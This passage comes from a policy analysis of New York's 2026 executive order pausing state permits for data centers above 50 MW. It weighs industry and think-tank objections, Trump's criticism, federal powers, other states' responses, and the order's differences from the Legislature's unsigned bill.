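- DataBank's expansion in Orangeburg is below 50 MW, its lawyer told the Rockland County Business Journal, so the order does not touch it.

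The $10 billion figure is therefore much too low if it includes STAMP at full price. Without STAMP, these cases don't support a total anywhere near that size. It would be more accurate to say that the order is delaying one project with an announced cost of $19 billion.

Even the $19 billion figure overstates what New York stands to lose. Stream asked for $715.9 million in relief from the state's 4 percent sales tax, which implies about $17.9 billion in taxable purchases such as servers, chips and building materials. That is about 94 percent of the project's cost, unless the request also covers equipment that Stream would replace later. Manufacturers outside New York would probably supply most of the computing equipment, so much of the $19 billion would never have reached local workers or businesses. Stream also hasn't canceled the project, and in July it was still buying the land.

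The table gives the position of the four main proposals.

| Project | Size | DEC applications on July 14 | Does the order stop it? | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP (Stream) | 500 MW | Incomplete, according to opponents | Very probably | Land deal continuing, with a final deadline of March 31, 2027 |
| Lansing (TeraWulf) | Up to about 300 MW | Unclear | Only if it needs a discretionary DEC permit | Town ban in dispute; new studies due in February 2027 |
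| Seneca Lake (Vulcan) | 107 MW, plus 200 MW requested | None for the conversion | Probably the expansion; perhaps not the conversion | No new application at DEC as of late July |
| East Fishkill (developer unclear) | Reported at up to 1,000 MW | Unclear | Yes, if it is still planned and needs a DEC permit | Town freeze could last until June 2029 |

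## What industry and think tanks object to, and the replies

Dan Diorio, executive vice president of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, responded to the order by predicting that investment and jobs would "flow elsewhere rather than to New York", Fox Business reported in *New York becomes first state to freeze new AI data centers*. Tech:NYC, which represents Meta and Google among others, welcomed the governor's approach to energy demand and community effects but called twelve months "far too long", WAMC reported.

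The Business Council of New York State's position on the order is less clear. In June the council's vice president, Ken Pokalsky, attacked the Act's "expansive and unworkable mandates" in a memo that Inside Climate News quoted. But the order leaves out the Act's permanent rules on renewable power and labor, so the memo doesn't show what the council thinks of the order. No council statement on the order had been found by early December.

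### Lost investment and jobs

The New York Building Congress, the construction industry's main association in New York City, warns of losing "tens of thousands" of jobs in its *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). The statement gives no source for the figure and doesn't separate construction jobs from permanent ones. The Lexington Institute had used the same phrase in *Pausing Data Centers Is Wrong For NY*, an April op-ed against the three-year bill.

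R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* also predicts lost investment and fewer jobs. The free-market think tank gives no estimate for New York, only national figures such as Morgan Stanley's forecast that large tech companies will spend nearly $3 trillion on AI projects through 2028.

The more specific figures come mostly from people with an interest in the answer. NetChoice, a trade association for tech companies, described a typical data center in its statement against the Act, *New York’s Data Center Moratorium Would Shut Out the Communities*. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) repeats a developer's projection for a site in Ilion, in Herkimer County. Commercial Observer's *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (2026) cites an estimate for Virginia by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission.

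| What the figure covers | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical data center costing $750 million | Nearly 1,800 | 300 | NetChoice, which tech companies fund |
| Ilion: 200 MW, plus housing and commercial space | More than 1,000 | More than 274 | The developer |
| STAMP: 500 MW | Not reported | 120 | Stream's plan, according to Investigative Post |
| Virginia's whole industry | 74,000 a year, both kinds together | (included at left) | JLARC, which Virginia's legislature funds |

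JLARC's figure is the most independent of these, but it can't be applied to New York because it is an economic estimate for Virginia's far larger industry. Cleanview, a market data company, counts 17,378 MW of large data centers operating in Virginia and 205 MW in New York. JLARC also found that most of the benefit came from construction.

NetChoice's figures allow a rough check of "tens of thousands". Cleanview counts 25 planned projects in New York. If developers built all of them:

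- Construction jobs: 25 × 1,800 = 45,000
- Permanent jobs: 25 × 300 = 7,500

So the Building Congress could be right about construction jobs, though they would be spread over many years and each would end when the building was finished. Its claim about permanent jobs can't be right, even on the industry's own numbers. Developers probably won't build all 25 projects. NYISO expects less than a quarter of the power in its May queue to be in use by 2040, and at that rate the totals fall to about 10,000 construction jobs and 1,700 permanent ones. New York's planned projects are larger than NetChoice's typical one, which would raise the construction figure.

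Even that overstates the loss from the order, because most of the jobs would still come if the projects went ahead later. The order would delay the jobs at projects that wait, and the state would lose all the jobs at any project that leaves for good. None of the critics has estimated how many projects would leave.

Some supporters of data centers object to judging them by the number of jobs they create. New York Focus reported on JPMorganChase's data center in Orangeburg, which received about $77 million in tax relief and produced a single permanent job. A defender of the deal told the publication that cost per job was an "outdated" measure and that union electricians regularly return to upgrade the site. The point about maintenance work is fair, but this defense also weakens the case for emphasizing jobs in press releases.

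The critics also point to money other states have received. In its statement on the order, *New York Chooses Stagnation Over Smart Data Center Policy*, NetChoice says data centers in Louisiana have brought more than $1.6 billion in contracts to local businesses and over $1 billion for roads and water systems. It names no source for either number. The contract total also overstates the local gain. If a Louisiana firm wins a $10 million contract and spends $7 million of it on equipment from another state, $3 million stays in Louisiana.

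Fox Business cites a Wall Street Journal report that 96 Pennsylvania households sold about 17,000 acres to the developer QTS for more than $500 million, at around $330,000 an acre. Those numbers can't all be right, since 17,000 acres at that price would cost $5.6 billion, but about 1,600 acres would fit the other figures. The average of more than $5 million per household is believable, but neighbors who didn't sell get none of that money.

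R Street's least plausible prediction is that AI companies may have to sell New Yorkers "special degraded products" or add a surcharge for the state. New York has very few hyperscale centers now, but its residents use the same chatbots and streaming services as everyone else because computers in other states can serve them.

### Projects moving to other states

AlleyWatch's *New York Just Declared War on the Future* (2026), an opinion piece on a New York startup news site, expects that if New York refuses to host data centers, developers will build the same capacity in Virginia, Texas, Georgia or overseas. City Journal's *New York’s Data Center Moratorium is a Huge Mistake*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute's magazine, also says the order tells investors to "build somewhere else". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, said the day after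 the signing that the data centers "will be built somewhere", and it fears they could go abroad.

If opponents are right that projects will move to other states, the pause will save the country no electricity. It could increase emissions, because upstate New York gets much of its power from dams and nuclear plants, and a project might move to a state that burns more coal. The difference in emissions would probably be smaller than those power sources suggest, because dams and nuclear plants can't produce more just because a data center opens nearby. An upstate project would therefore also cause power plants to burn more gas.

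The reply is that Hochul justified the order as a way to protect New York's grid, bills and water, not to cut national power use, and a data center in Texas uses none of New York's water. But a project that moved to Pennsylvania or New Jersey would connect to PJM, the neighboring grid, and if PJM became short of power, it would have less to send New York in an emergency.

The moratorium also seems unlikely to drive away many projects, since few of the largest had come to New York. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) cites a report by the real estate company JLL that ranks the state's commercial electricity rates second-highest in North America. City Journal argued against the Act in June but called New York "an unattractive locale for hyperscalers". Upstate United, a business group that opposes the order, conceded in Washington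 Free Beacon's *Hochul’s Halt of Data Center Construction in New York Is Met With* (2026) that developers were "far more likely" to approach Virginia and Texas. If hyperscalers already avoid New York, it is hard to argue that the state is losing a fortune by pausing them.

The argument is stronger for projects at an early stage, because developers can easily drop a site when they have spent little on it. Brent Gilfedder, a partner at the law firm King & Spalding, asked in Commercial Observer why anyone hoping to start building within two or three years would choose New York "given the uncertainty". Nina Roket of the law firm Olshan said lenders lose interest when an operator can't tell what the rules will be.

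DC Byte's *What New York’s Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market* (2026) similarly says that some early projects that don't need to be near New York City could move or be canceled, but that companies serving the city's banks and consumers are unlikely to leave over a one-year pause. DC Byte sells data to the industry, so it has no obvious reason to play down the damage. It estimates that a little more than 2 GW is committed or in early stages, about a fifth of the 9,797 MW that Cleanview lists as planned. DC Byte's estimate is much closer to NYISO's forecast and is probably the better guide to what New York could lose.

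DC Byte cites Singapore as its example of relocation. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, and over the next three years investment moved to nearby Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia. The case is a useful warning about long pauses, but Singapore is a small island whose neighbors offered cheap land within easy reach of the same customers. New York's pause would have to run well past its target to last as long as Singapore's.

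Commercial Observer argues that slow grid connections make the pause worse, because developers facing one delay won't accept another. It cites the energy nonprofit RMI, which found that connections took almost five years on average by 2024, but that figure is for power plants and batteries, not data centers. The two waits can also overlap, since a New York project keeps its place in NYISO's queue while DEC holds its permits. A developer who needs three years to get power may lose much less than a year to the order.

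The rival states have become less welcoming, too. Georgia lets its main utility impose minimum bills on new customers above 100 MW. Texas Governor Greg Abbott called in June for rules to keep residents from paying for data centers' infrastructure. Arizona paused new sales tax breaks for data centers for three years, Axios reported, and in July Virginia began taxing the electricity they use. Less than two weeks before Hochul signed her order, QTS withdrew from the Digital Gateway, a huge development planned for Virginia's Prince William County. Data Center Frontier's *When Buildability Breaks* treats the project's collapse and New York's order as signs of the same trend, in which permits and local opposition increasingly decide what gets built. Texas still has far more capacity planned than New York, but developers can't assume that any state will be easy to build in.

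By early December, no company had publicly moved a project out of New York because of the order. TeraWulf was still preparing its Lansing application, and Stream had extended its land deal instead of abandoning it. NYISO's queue of large loads kept growing between May and September, so developers did not rush to withdraw. New York may still have lost projects, because developers lose little by leaving a connection request in place, and a company that rules out New York has no reason to announce it. The number of new projects that apply in 2027, compared with similar states, would be better evidence.

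### "Closed for business"

NetChoice says the order signals to developers that New York is "closed for business". The Data Center Coalition said the same about the Act in June, and Diorio used the phrase about Maine's bill, according to Capacity. Since the industry also says this about moratoriums elsewhere, it is weak evidence of how investors see New York in particular.

City Journal supports the claim with the state comptroller's figures on people leaving the state. Households earning more than $500,000 left at the highest rate in 2024, roughly one in a hundred. But that was two years before the order, and families' reasons for moving have little to do with where companies build data centers.

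New York remains largely open to technology companies. The week before the signing, Hochul celebrated the first concrete pour at Micron's $100 billion chip campus near Syracuse. Bisnow suggests that the order could undo the efforts that attracted companies like Micron, but the order exempts facilities that mainly serve manufacturing. The New York Building Congress acknowledged in *NY Building Congress, Contractors Decry Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that "some business organizations embraced" the order, but didn't name them.

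NetChoice makes a better point when it calls the freeze "effectively indefinite". The order sets no one-year limit, as Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) also notes, so investors have no known end date to plan around.

Independent Women (2026), a conservative group, expects the "temporary" pause to become permanent, as happened with fracking, which the Legislature banned by law in 2020. Hochul says she wants data centers in places that want them, which makes a ban less likely. But Governor Paterson hadn't announced a ban when he ordered the fracking study either, and another governor was in office by the time it ended. The fracking precedent is a good reason to demand a deadline, though it is a poor guide to whether this pause will become permanent.

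Hochul answered the critics at the Capitol two days after the signing. She said companies will look for the state with the clearest rules and "they'll come back to New York on our terms", according to WSKG's *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (2026). DC Byte thinks this is possible, because clear rules on grid costs and connections would make New York easier to plan for. Her answer holds only if the state produces those rules soon. A late study full of things DPS "may" consider would leave developers without the rules they had waited for.

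Upstate United makes the related complaint that the moratorium "strips away local control". Towns can still reject data centers, but the order weakens their power to approve them. Genesee County, for example, can approve Stream's project and still not get it while DEC has the permits on hold.

### Lost tax revenue

Several critics warn that New York will lose tax revenue. R Street says state and local revenue will fall if companies leave, and Carlo Scissura, president of the Building Congress, told Commercial Observer that other states would get "the jobs, the tax base". Neither gives an amount.

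Developers are asking the state to give up the biggest possible source of revenue. Stream alone wants $1.43 billion in sales tax relief, according to Orleans Hub. If New York grants the exemption, it will collect no sales tax on the exempt purchases whether Stream builds or not. Supporters of exemptions would answer that Stream might not come without one. That may be true, but New York would not collect the sales tax in that case either.

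Income tax from permanent staff wouldn't offset the state's half of the sales tax relief, which comes to $716 million. If Stream's 120 employees earned $100,000 each and paid 5.5 percent in state income tax, New York would collect $660,000 a year. Construction wages would bring in more income tax for a few years.

The most serious loss would be to local governments. Supporters of STAMP expect it to bring them hundreds of millions of dollars, and losing its share could hurt a rural school district far more than a gap in income tax would hurt the state. A one-year delay postpones that money, which is lost only if the project is canceled.

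A full account would also subtract the subsidies that existing data centers receive. At least seven get discounted power from the state, including centers owned by Amazon, Yahoo and DataBank, according to Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Support for S9182 A May A10852 A Kelles* (2026). The state's power authority gives companies of all kinds nearly $1 billion in such subsidies, by the watchdog's count.

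That imbalance is the main reason the American Economic Liberties Project, a think tank on the left that campaigns against corporate concentration, applauded the order. Its *Economic Liberties Applauds New York State Data Center Moratorium* (2026) says tech companies have secured "enormous public benefits" in closed-door deals while residents absorb the costs. The problem is real, but the Legislature has to fix it by changing the tax law, because a pause on wetland permits doesn't.

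If New York ends the exemption, that could affect companies' choice of location more than the pause does. Foley & Lardner's *New York’s AI Data Center Moratorium* warns that losing the exemption would raise the cost of processors and electrical equipment, even for projects already under development. For Stream, the loss would add $1.43 billion, about 7.5 percent of the project's announced cost, and the added cost would remain after DPS finished its study. Ohio and Arizona have also stopped granting new exemptions.

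### The 50 MW line

Industry figures told Bisnow that the moratorium's threshold was too low, since many new hyperscale sites exceed 100 MW. Laura Shindell of Food & Water Watch, however, noted that it leaves out smaller data centers that communities have opposed, according to Newsday. City Journal doubts that any threshold will last, because AI is spreading into ordinary business computing and what looks exceptional in 2026 may soon be normal.

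Size thresholds vary widely among other states' bills. In June, the Rockefeller Institute compared 14 moratorium proposals, including the Act. Four applied at 100 MW, one at 50, one at 25, two at 20, one at 5 and one at 1, while four gave no size. A 50 MW threshold is within that range, but the range is too wide for this to be much of a defense.

The 100 MW threshold the industry prefers would have changed little for the best-known proposals. Besides Stream's and TeraWulf's, the Rockefeller Institute describes projects of 635 MW in Massena, 300 MW in Tonawanda, 200 MW in Ilion and 180 MW in Albany. All of these exceed 100 MW. Newsday reports that the 50 MW threshold covers most of the proposals in NYISO's queue. That threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as any cutoff would be, but a 100 MW threshold would still have stopped most of the same power demand.

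The 50 MW threshold matters more for projects near it. Blockfusion plans to start an AI campus in Niagara Falls at 25 MW and later expand it past 50 MW. DC Byte thinks building in phases won't let Blockfusion avoid the pause, although it is still unsettled how the order treats phases that nobody has applied for.

Gilfedder expects some developers to build at "30, 40, or 49 megawatts" to stay under the 50 MW threshold. Commercial Observer compares this to New York apartment developers who stop at 99 units to avoid a wage requirement. Two 49 MW centers in different towns would avoid the order and still draw 98 MW from the grid, possibly with two sets of generators. Moving the threshold wouldn't prevent this, because developers would build just below the new one. A charge for each megawatt would work better, because the 51st megawatt would cost about as much as the 50th.

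### Better rates instead of a freeze

The most serious objection is that Hochul's aim is reasonable but a moratorium is the wrong way to pursue it. The Building Congress wants "fair cost allocation" and coordinated grid planning. ITIF says government should "move faster to establish sensible rules" instead of making industry slow down. Independent Women points out that the PSC was already working on connection rules, cost allocation and rates for large customers before the governor stopped permits.

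Earthjustice (2026) welcomed the order on the day it was signed, but called it "just a start" and said that the PSC would develop many of the binding measures, including special rates for data centers. The PSC had adopted no such rates by early December, which is an argument for holding projects back until it does. But a data center permitted in 2026 would take years to build and connect, so the PSC could probably finish its rates before the project used much power. The danger is that a developer signs a connection agreement under the old terms, which the order doesn't prevent.

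NetChoice says other states have already shown that customers can be protected without a freeze. It cites the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which developers cover the full cost of their energy, water and infrastructure. According to WSKG, President Trump secured the pledge from leading tech companies. A pledge is weaker than a rate that regulators can enforce, and smaller developers who never signed it are not bound by it.

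Georgia is a better example of how a state can write rates while developers keep building. Its utility regulators approved their rule for customers above 100 MW in January 2025. However, Commercial Observer reports that the same regulators are investigating whether data centers are shifting fuel costs onto other customers, so it is not yet clear that the rates work.

The Building Congress also argues that a pause will raise household bills, because New York has to modernize its grid anyway and ordinary customers will pay a larger share of the cost without data centers. But that share is larger only compared with a future in which data centers help pay, not compared with what customers pay now. The savings customers would miss out on are also uncertain, because they depend on the grid having spare capacity, and it had very little in the summer of 2026.

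Several critics think the debate over data centers distracts from the shortage of electricity supply. Ken Girardin of the Manhattan Institute told the Free Beacon that Albany's own policies "sent electricity rates to the moon", and blamed the 2019 climate law for discouraging new power plants. The group Independent Women also blames the 2021 closure of the Indian Point nuclear plant and the state's refusals to permit gas pipelines. The critics are right that data centers didn't cause New York's high rates. But a shortage, whatever its cause, makes adding a 500 MW customer riskier, and nobody can build a nuclear plant or a major pipeline during the planned one-year pause.

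Rates also can't deal with noise, warm water returned to a lake, or a power line through a wetland. The critics offer little on these problems beyond general support for standards, and a permit pause at least stops the state from approving harmful projects while it studies the effects. The critics have the stronger argument on bills. If Hochul mainly wanted to protect customers, she could have delayed new connection agreements until the PSC adopted its rates. She paused environmental permits instead, and DEC can resume issuing them before any new rate exists.

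## President Trump's condemnation and the national response

On July 15, the day after Hochul signed the order, President Trump condemned it on Truth Social. He wrote that New York had made "a terrible decision", according to Reuters' *Trump criticizes New York data center moratorium* (2026), and told the state to change its policy "IMMEDIATELY". The full post, in Newsquawk's *US President Trump says New York should change data center policy immediately*, contains no threat to sue, withhold federal money or send in a federal agency.

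### Checking Trump's claims

Trump falsely wrote that Hochul had "terminated all Data Centers being built, or to be built" in the state. The order pauses only some state permits and, as Beveridge & Diamond note, does not affect local permits. A developer who already had the necessary DEC permits could keep building on the day Trump posted.

He also said she had acted "for political reasons". The election-year timing suggests that politics played some part, but that doesn't affect whether the pause is good policy.

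The post named Alabama, Florida, Texas and Arizona as states now seeking the companies. These states may still want the industry, but at least three have become more demanding and are less open to it than Trump implied. Arizona stopped granting new tax incentives to data centers on July 1, two weeks before the post, and a Florida law from May keeps the cost of their infrastructure off other customers' bills, according to McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* (2026). Texas paused grid approvals for data centers 19 days after the post.

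Trump called data centers "Money Machines" and their taxes and jobs "LIQUID GOLD". That description fits some small towns. In Quincy, Washington, data centers make up more than half of the local property tax base, according to an investor's case for the industry summarized in Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). The description is much harder to defend for New York's state budget, since Stream has asked for $1.43 billion in sales tax relief for a project with 120 permanent jobs.

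He also wrote that data centers "must pay for their own Water and Power". The main federal commitment on power, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 4, is voluntary. On July 21, six days after the post, a House committee unanimously approved H.R. 9340, a bill to put ratepayer protections into law. There would be little need for the bill if companies already had to pay.

Trump went further in an interview that aired on August 23, saying data centers were not taking power from the grid because "they're making their own power plants." Some are, but others will use the grid, as Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026) points out. Most of the large projects in New York's queue don't plan to generate their own power.

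Trump ended the post by warning that the US could lose data centers and AI to China. But he had just predicted that the projects would go to other states, which would keep them in the country. In the August interview he said the country was ahead of China in AI "by a lot". New York has so few large data centers that a one-year pause there can hardly change the national total. The warning would be more plausible if many states copied New York.

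### Hochul's answer

Hochul replied on social media within hours, saying in essence that New Yorkers deserve more than scraps (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*). She was probably responding to Trump's statement that "any leftover" from the data centers would go back to the state and the local community. The next day she held a roundtable at the Capitol with elected officials, nonprofit leaders and community members, WXXI News reported.

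Axios noted that Trump and Hochul both want companies to pay for the energy they demand. But Trump would let companies build on the basis of a pledge, while Hochul has held back permits until the state finishes its study.

Trump later directed his remarks at the whole country. On August 31 he wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", and added, "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame." He was warning of economic harm and did not threaten federal punishment. Hochul was still defending the pause in October. By early December, the pressure Dalban described was coming from lawmakers who thought the moratorium was too weak.

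### What the federal government could do

A president cannot cancel a governor's executive order. States control land use and mostly leave it to towns, and New York issues wetland and water-withdrawal permits under its own laws. To override the order, the administration would have to show that the pause conflicts with an existing federal law, or Congress would have to pass a new one.

The federal government has more influence over permits that DEC issues under federal programs:

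- **Air permits.** DEC issues some of these under the Clean Air Act, with approval from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA can penalize a state that runs its program badly, and eventually take the program over, but that usually takes so long that the pause might end first.
- **Water quality certifications.** A developer who needs a federal permit to fill a wetland generally also needs the state to certify that the work meets water quality standards. Under the Clean Water Act, a state that doesn't act on a request within a year loses its say. If DEC held such a request past that limit, the federal permit could go ahead without it, though the developer would still need any separate state wetland permit.

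The administration could also sue, arguing that the order burdens interstate commerce. That case would be hard to win because the order treats New York and out-of-state developers alike. Withholding federal grants would also be open to legal challenge, since a president generally can't add conditions to money that Congress has already approved. But a delay in payment could still hurt the state while the courts considered the dispute.

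It is unclear whether the administration took any of these steps against New York after the July post. That month, the EPA did help data centers nationally by issuing guidance that power plants not connected to the public grid are exempt from the federal Acid Rain Program. A New York developer who built such a plant would not have to comply with that program, but would still need an air permit from DEC.

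### The federal case on large loads

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed it to consider reforms to how large customers connect to the transmission system, and FERC opened proceeding RM26-4. The proposal generally covers customers above 20 MW, so it includes many data centers too small to fall under Hochul's order.

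FERC asked whether customers who agree to cut their power use on request should move through connection studies faster, perhaps in 60 days. That could save a developer a lot of time, but it would not change state environmental permitting, so a 200 MW project could get its study in 60 days and then wait a year for its DEC permits.

NARUC, the national association of state utility commissions, urged FERC to make clear that it was not claiming power over retail sales, which NARUC called the "exclusive jurisdiction" of the states. NARUC was defending its own members' powers, but federal law does largely reserve retail sales to the states.

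In June, FERC issued separate "show-cause" orders instead of one national rule. Each order requires a grid operator to justify its existing rules or change them. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said the approach would advance both speed and "respect for state authority," according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). So a month before Hochul acted, the federal agency most involved with data centers had avoided a direct conflict with the states.

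FERC could still complicate New York's plans for who pays for grid upgrades. It asked whether large customers should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need, and whether they should then be repaid over time through credits. If a data center paid $300 million for upgrades and later received $300 million in credits funded by other customers, it would in effect have lent the money, and the other customers would have paid for the equipment. That would be hard to reconcile with the "beneficiary pays" principle.

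### Democrats and Republicans both divided

Senator Bernie Sanders, who had introduced a national moratorium bill in March, said on the day of the signing that an idea once considered "radical" was becoming a reality. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced the House version on June 24. Axios reports that their pause would end only after Congress passed broad AI safety legislation, while McGuireWoods says it would last until studies of the environmental and economic effects are done. If Axios is right, the pause could last indefinitely.

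Kristen Gonzalez said Hochul's order would "certainly support" other governors considering moratorium bills. AI advocates feared it would have this effect, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026). Axios suggested that governors might copy Hochul by acting through executive order while still negotiating a broader bill.

But some Democrats opposed the pause, including Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, who warned that "China wins" (Bennett, 2026, *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*). Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the pause "backwards".

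Republicans were just as split. Ken Paxton, the party's Senate nominee in Texas, supported his own state's pause, according to the conservative news site The Daily Wire. Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, and Stacy Garrity, the nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, called for halts or restrictions on certain projects. As candidates, none of the three could impose a pause.

The polls help explain why they broke with Trump. An Annenberg survey found that 61 percent of Americans, including 54 percent of Republicans, opposed a new data center in their community. The question was only about their own community, so the result doesn't prove that the same people want a statewide moratorium. Build American AI, an industry advocacy group, responded to the opposition by preparing a $50 million campaign that would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

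### What other states did

The table lists the main state measures since Hochul's order. New Jersey's may slightly predate it, because McGuireWoods give only the month.

| State | Date in 2026 | Measure | Does it pause projects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | July | A separate class of electricity customer for large loads | No |
| Texas | August 3 | The governor halts grid approvals during an audit | Yes |
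| Pennsylvania | August 18 | Executive order makes state permits depend on local approval | Only where local approval is missing |
| Maryland | September 23 | The governor proposes regulations | No |

Texas came closest to matching New York's moratorium. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, told the state's utility commission and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center seeking a connection before any more could move forward. ERCOT had requests for more than 474 GW, about 90 percent of it for data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The data center share, roughly 427 GW, is about 30 times everything in New York's queue in September. Companies can't build everything requested in Texas soon, since the total is more than five times the state's record peak demand.

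McGuireWoods and Beveridge & Diamond call the Texas measure a moratorium, while Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) emphasizes that Abbott acted by letter and banned nothing. The distinction made little practical difference to developers waiting to connect.

Abbott's audit collects information on each project's power and water sources, expected tax breaks, ownership and plans to limit noise. New York's study covers data centers as a class. The Texas approach is better for finding speculative projects, which are also a large part of New York's problem. New York's is better for measuring the combined effect many data centers would have on a region. The pause also had a drawback for planners. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reports that officials thought it could affect ERCOT's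 next long-term demand forecast.

Texas environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again by November 18, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026). Those reviews had therefore restarted within about three and a half months, while New York's pause, by then four months old, was still in force. It is unclear whether Texas has also resumed approving grid connections or whether ERCOT has finished the audit.

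Abbott issued a directive on data centers on June 10, five weeks before Hochul signed her order, and the size of the Texas queue gave him plenty of reason to act, so the Texas pause should not be credited to her.

Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, set conditions for data centers instead of pausing them. His order requires developers of projects with a peak demand above 25 MW to pay all the capital costs of the power plants and grid upgrades they need, sign community benefit agreements, conserve water and use a growing share of clean energy. McGuireWoods calls these requirements binding on all such projects, but also describes a separate track for developers who don't commit to them. On that track, state environmental regulators won't begin their review until the developer has every local approval. Developers can apparently decline the requirements, but they would face a slower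 review and lose access to a state tax exemption.

On either track, the state issues permits only after local governments have approved the project. McGuireWoods warns that this could amount to a moratorium in many places. That would be true in towns that refuse data centers, but a town that wants one can still have it, which is close to what Hochul says she wants for New York.

Pennsylvania's rules also weaken the prediction that New York's projects will move there. Shapiro's order covers a 30 MW data center, which is too small to fall under Hochul's. A 200 MW project could avoid the permit pause by moving to Pennsylvania, but it would need local approval there and would have to pay for its own power supply if it wanted the faster track.

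Maryland Governor Wes Moore announced a data center plan on September 23 that did not include a pause (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*).

Legislatures have been more reluctant than governors to stop projects. McGuireWoods counts moratorium bills in at least 15 states in 2026. An undated paper on the North Dakota Legislature's website reports that such bills failed in Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wisconsin, and Maine's governor vetoed another in April. Most of those legislatures finish their work by early summer, so they probably rejected the bills before Hochul acted, and the votes are a poor measure of her influence. The sessions that begin in January 2027 will be a better test.

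Ohio could go further than any of these states, because its voters may vote in 2027 on a proposal to ban data centers that need 25 MW or more.

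## How the unsigned bill differs from the order

The bill passed by New York's Legislature goes well beyond Hochul's order. The order pauses permits, but on grid costs it mostly tells agencies to "consider" solutions, the word Davis Polk uses for the grid fund. An agency can consider a charge on data centers and then decide against it. The bill would leave agencies and developers much less choice, and most of its rules would continue after its one-year freeze ended.

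The table compares Davis Polk's summary of the order with the bill's text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible data center development act* (2026).

| | The order | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 50 MW | 20 MW for the freeze, hearings, rates and community funding; 5 MW for renewable energy and labor; 1 MW for efficiency goals |
| Length of the pause | Until DPS finishes its study | One year from signing |
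| DEC approvals on hold | Discretionary ones | All of them, including simple registrations |
| Projects under construction | No exemption | Exempt from the freeze if work has started by the day of signing |
| Complete applications | Exempt if DEC found them complete before July 14 | No exemption |
| Rate classes | None | Separate electric, gas and water rates by June 1, 2030 |
| Renewable energy | DPS must consider making data centers fund clean supply | One-third of consumption from 2030, two-thirds from 2035, 90 percent from 2040 |
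| Labor standards | Advice for towns negotiating with developers | Prevailing wages or a union agreement, apprenticeships, and American iron and steel |
| Public hearings | One on the statewide study | One for each project, and at least five on the statewide study |
| Host-community funding | Voluntary | Mandatory, in an amount the PSC sets |

Gonzalez's own summary of the bill, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (New York State Senate, 2026), wrongly gives the smallest threshold, the one for efficiency goals, as 5 MW. The bill applies those goals to every data center of 1 MW or more. A company with a 2 MW server hall could easily miss this duty by relying on the summary.

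### Two pauses with different gaps

The Act would close the main way around Hochul's order, which still lets developers use simple registrations and general permits. It would bar DEC from issuing a "registration, license, or other form of approval" to any data center of 20 MW or more. Builders who disturb an acre or more of soil generally need coverage under DEC's general stormwater permit. If that coverage counts as an approval, which seems likely, few developers could start a large data center during the Act's freeze.

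The Act also covers bitcoin mines more clearly than the order does, because its definition includes "data processing services" and "computing infrastructure". But it combines buildings only if they are on the same site and have a common owner or operator, so a company's data center would not be combined with an unrelated company's next door.

The order is stronger on timing because it avoids a problem in the Act, whose freeze could end six months before the state's report was due. Climate Families NY, one of the groups behind a December 2 rally for the Act, still objects in *Gov. Hochul* that the state is hurrying a "shoddy" review that would end the moratorium.

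The complaint about quality has more merit. The Act would require 120 days of public comment on the draft report and hearings in at least five regions, the same terms that legislators asked the PSC for in October. It also specifies some of the data DEC must collect, such as noise levels from the property line out to half a mile and the temperature of water entering and leaving. DEC would have to study health and pollution effects on Indigenous nations within ten miles of a data center, which would include the Tonawanda Seneca Nation if Stream builds at STAMP.

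### A 30 MW project that hasn't started

The order doesn't cover a 30 MW data center, so DEC can process its applications normally. If Hochul signed the Act on December 31, 2026, DEC couldn't approve anything for the project until December 31, 2027.

The developer would also have to hold a public hearing in the host community at least three months before DEC issued a permit, and give residents 30 days' notice of it. The bill does not prohibit holding the hearing during the freeze. To get a permit on the first possible day, the developer would need to notify residents by the end of August 2027 and hold the hearing by the end of September. Waiting until the freeze ended to schedule the hearing would add at least four months.

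A developer who still needs one DEC permit but can lawfully begin other work could avoid the freeze by starting construction before Hochul signs the bill. But the bill doesn't define "commencing construction", and a developer who had only cleared a few trees just before she signed would have a weak case.

Cutting the project to 19 MW would avoid the freeze, the hearing, the special rates and the community payments, but the renewable energy and labor rules would still apply.

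In Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk Puts Dozens Of Projects*, an energy lawyer, Coates, called the bill's 20 MW threshold "a pretty low bar" that would cover nearly every data center development. The order already covers most projects in NYISO's queue, so the lower threshold matters mainly for smaller ones, such as Blockfusion's 25 MW first phase in Niagara Falls.

### A 200 MW project already under construction

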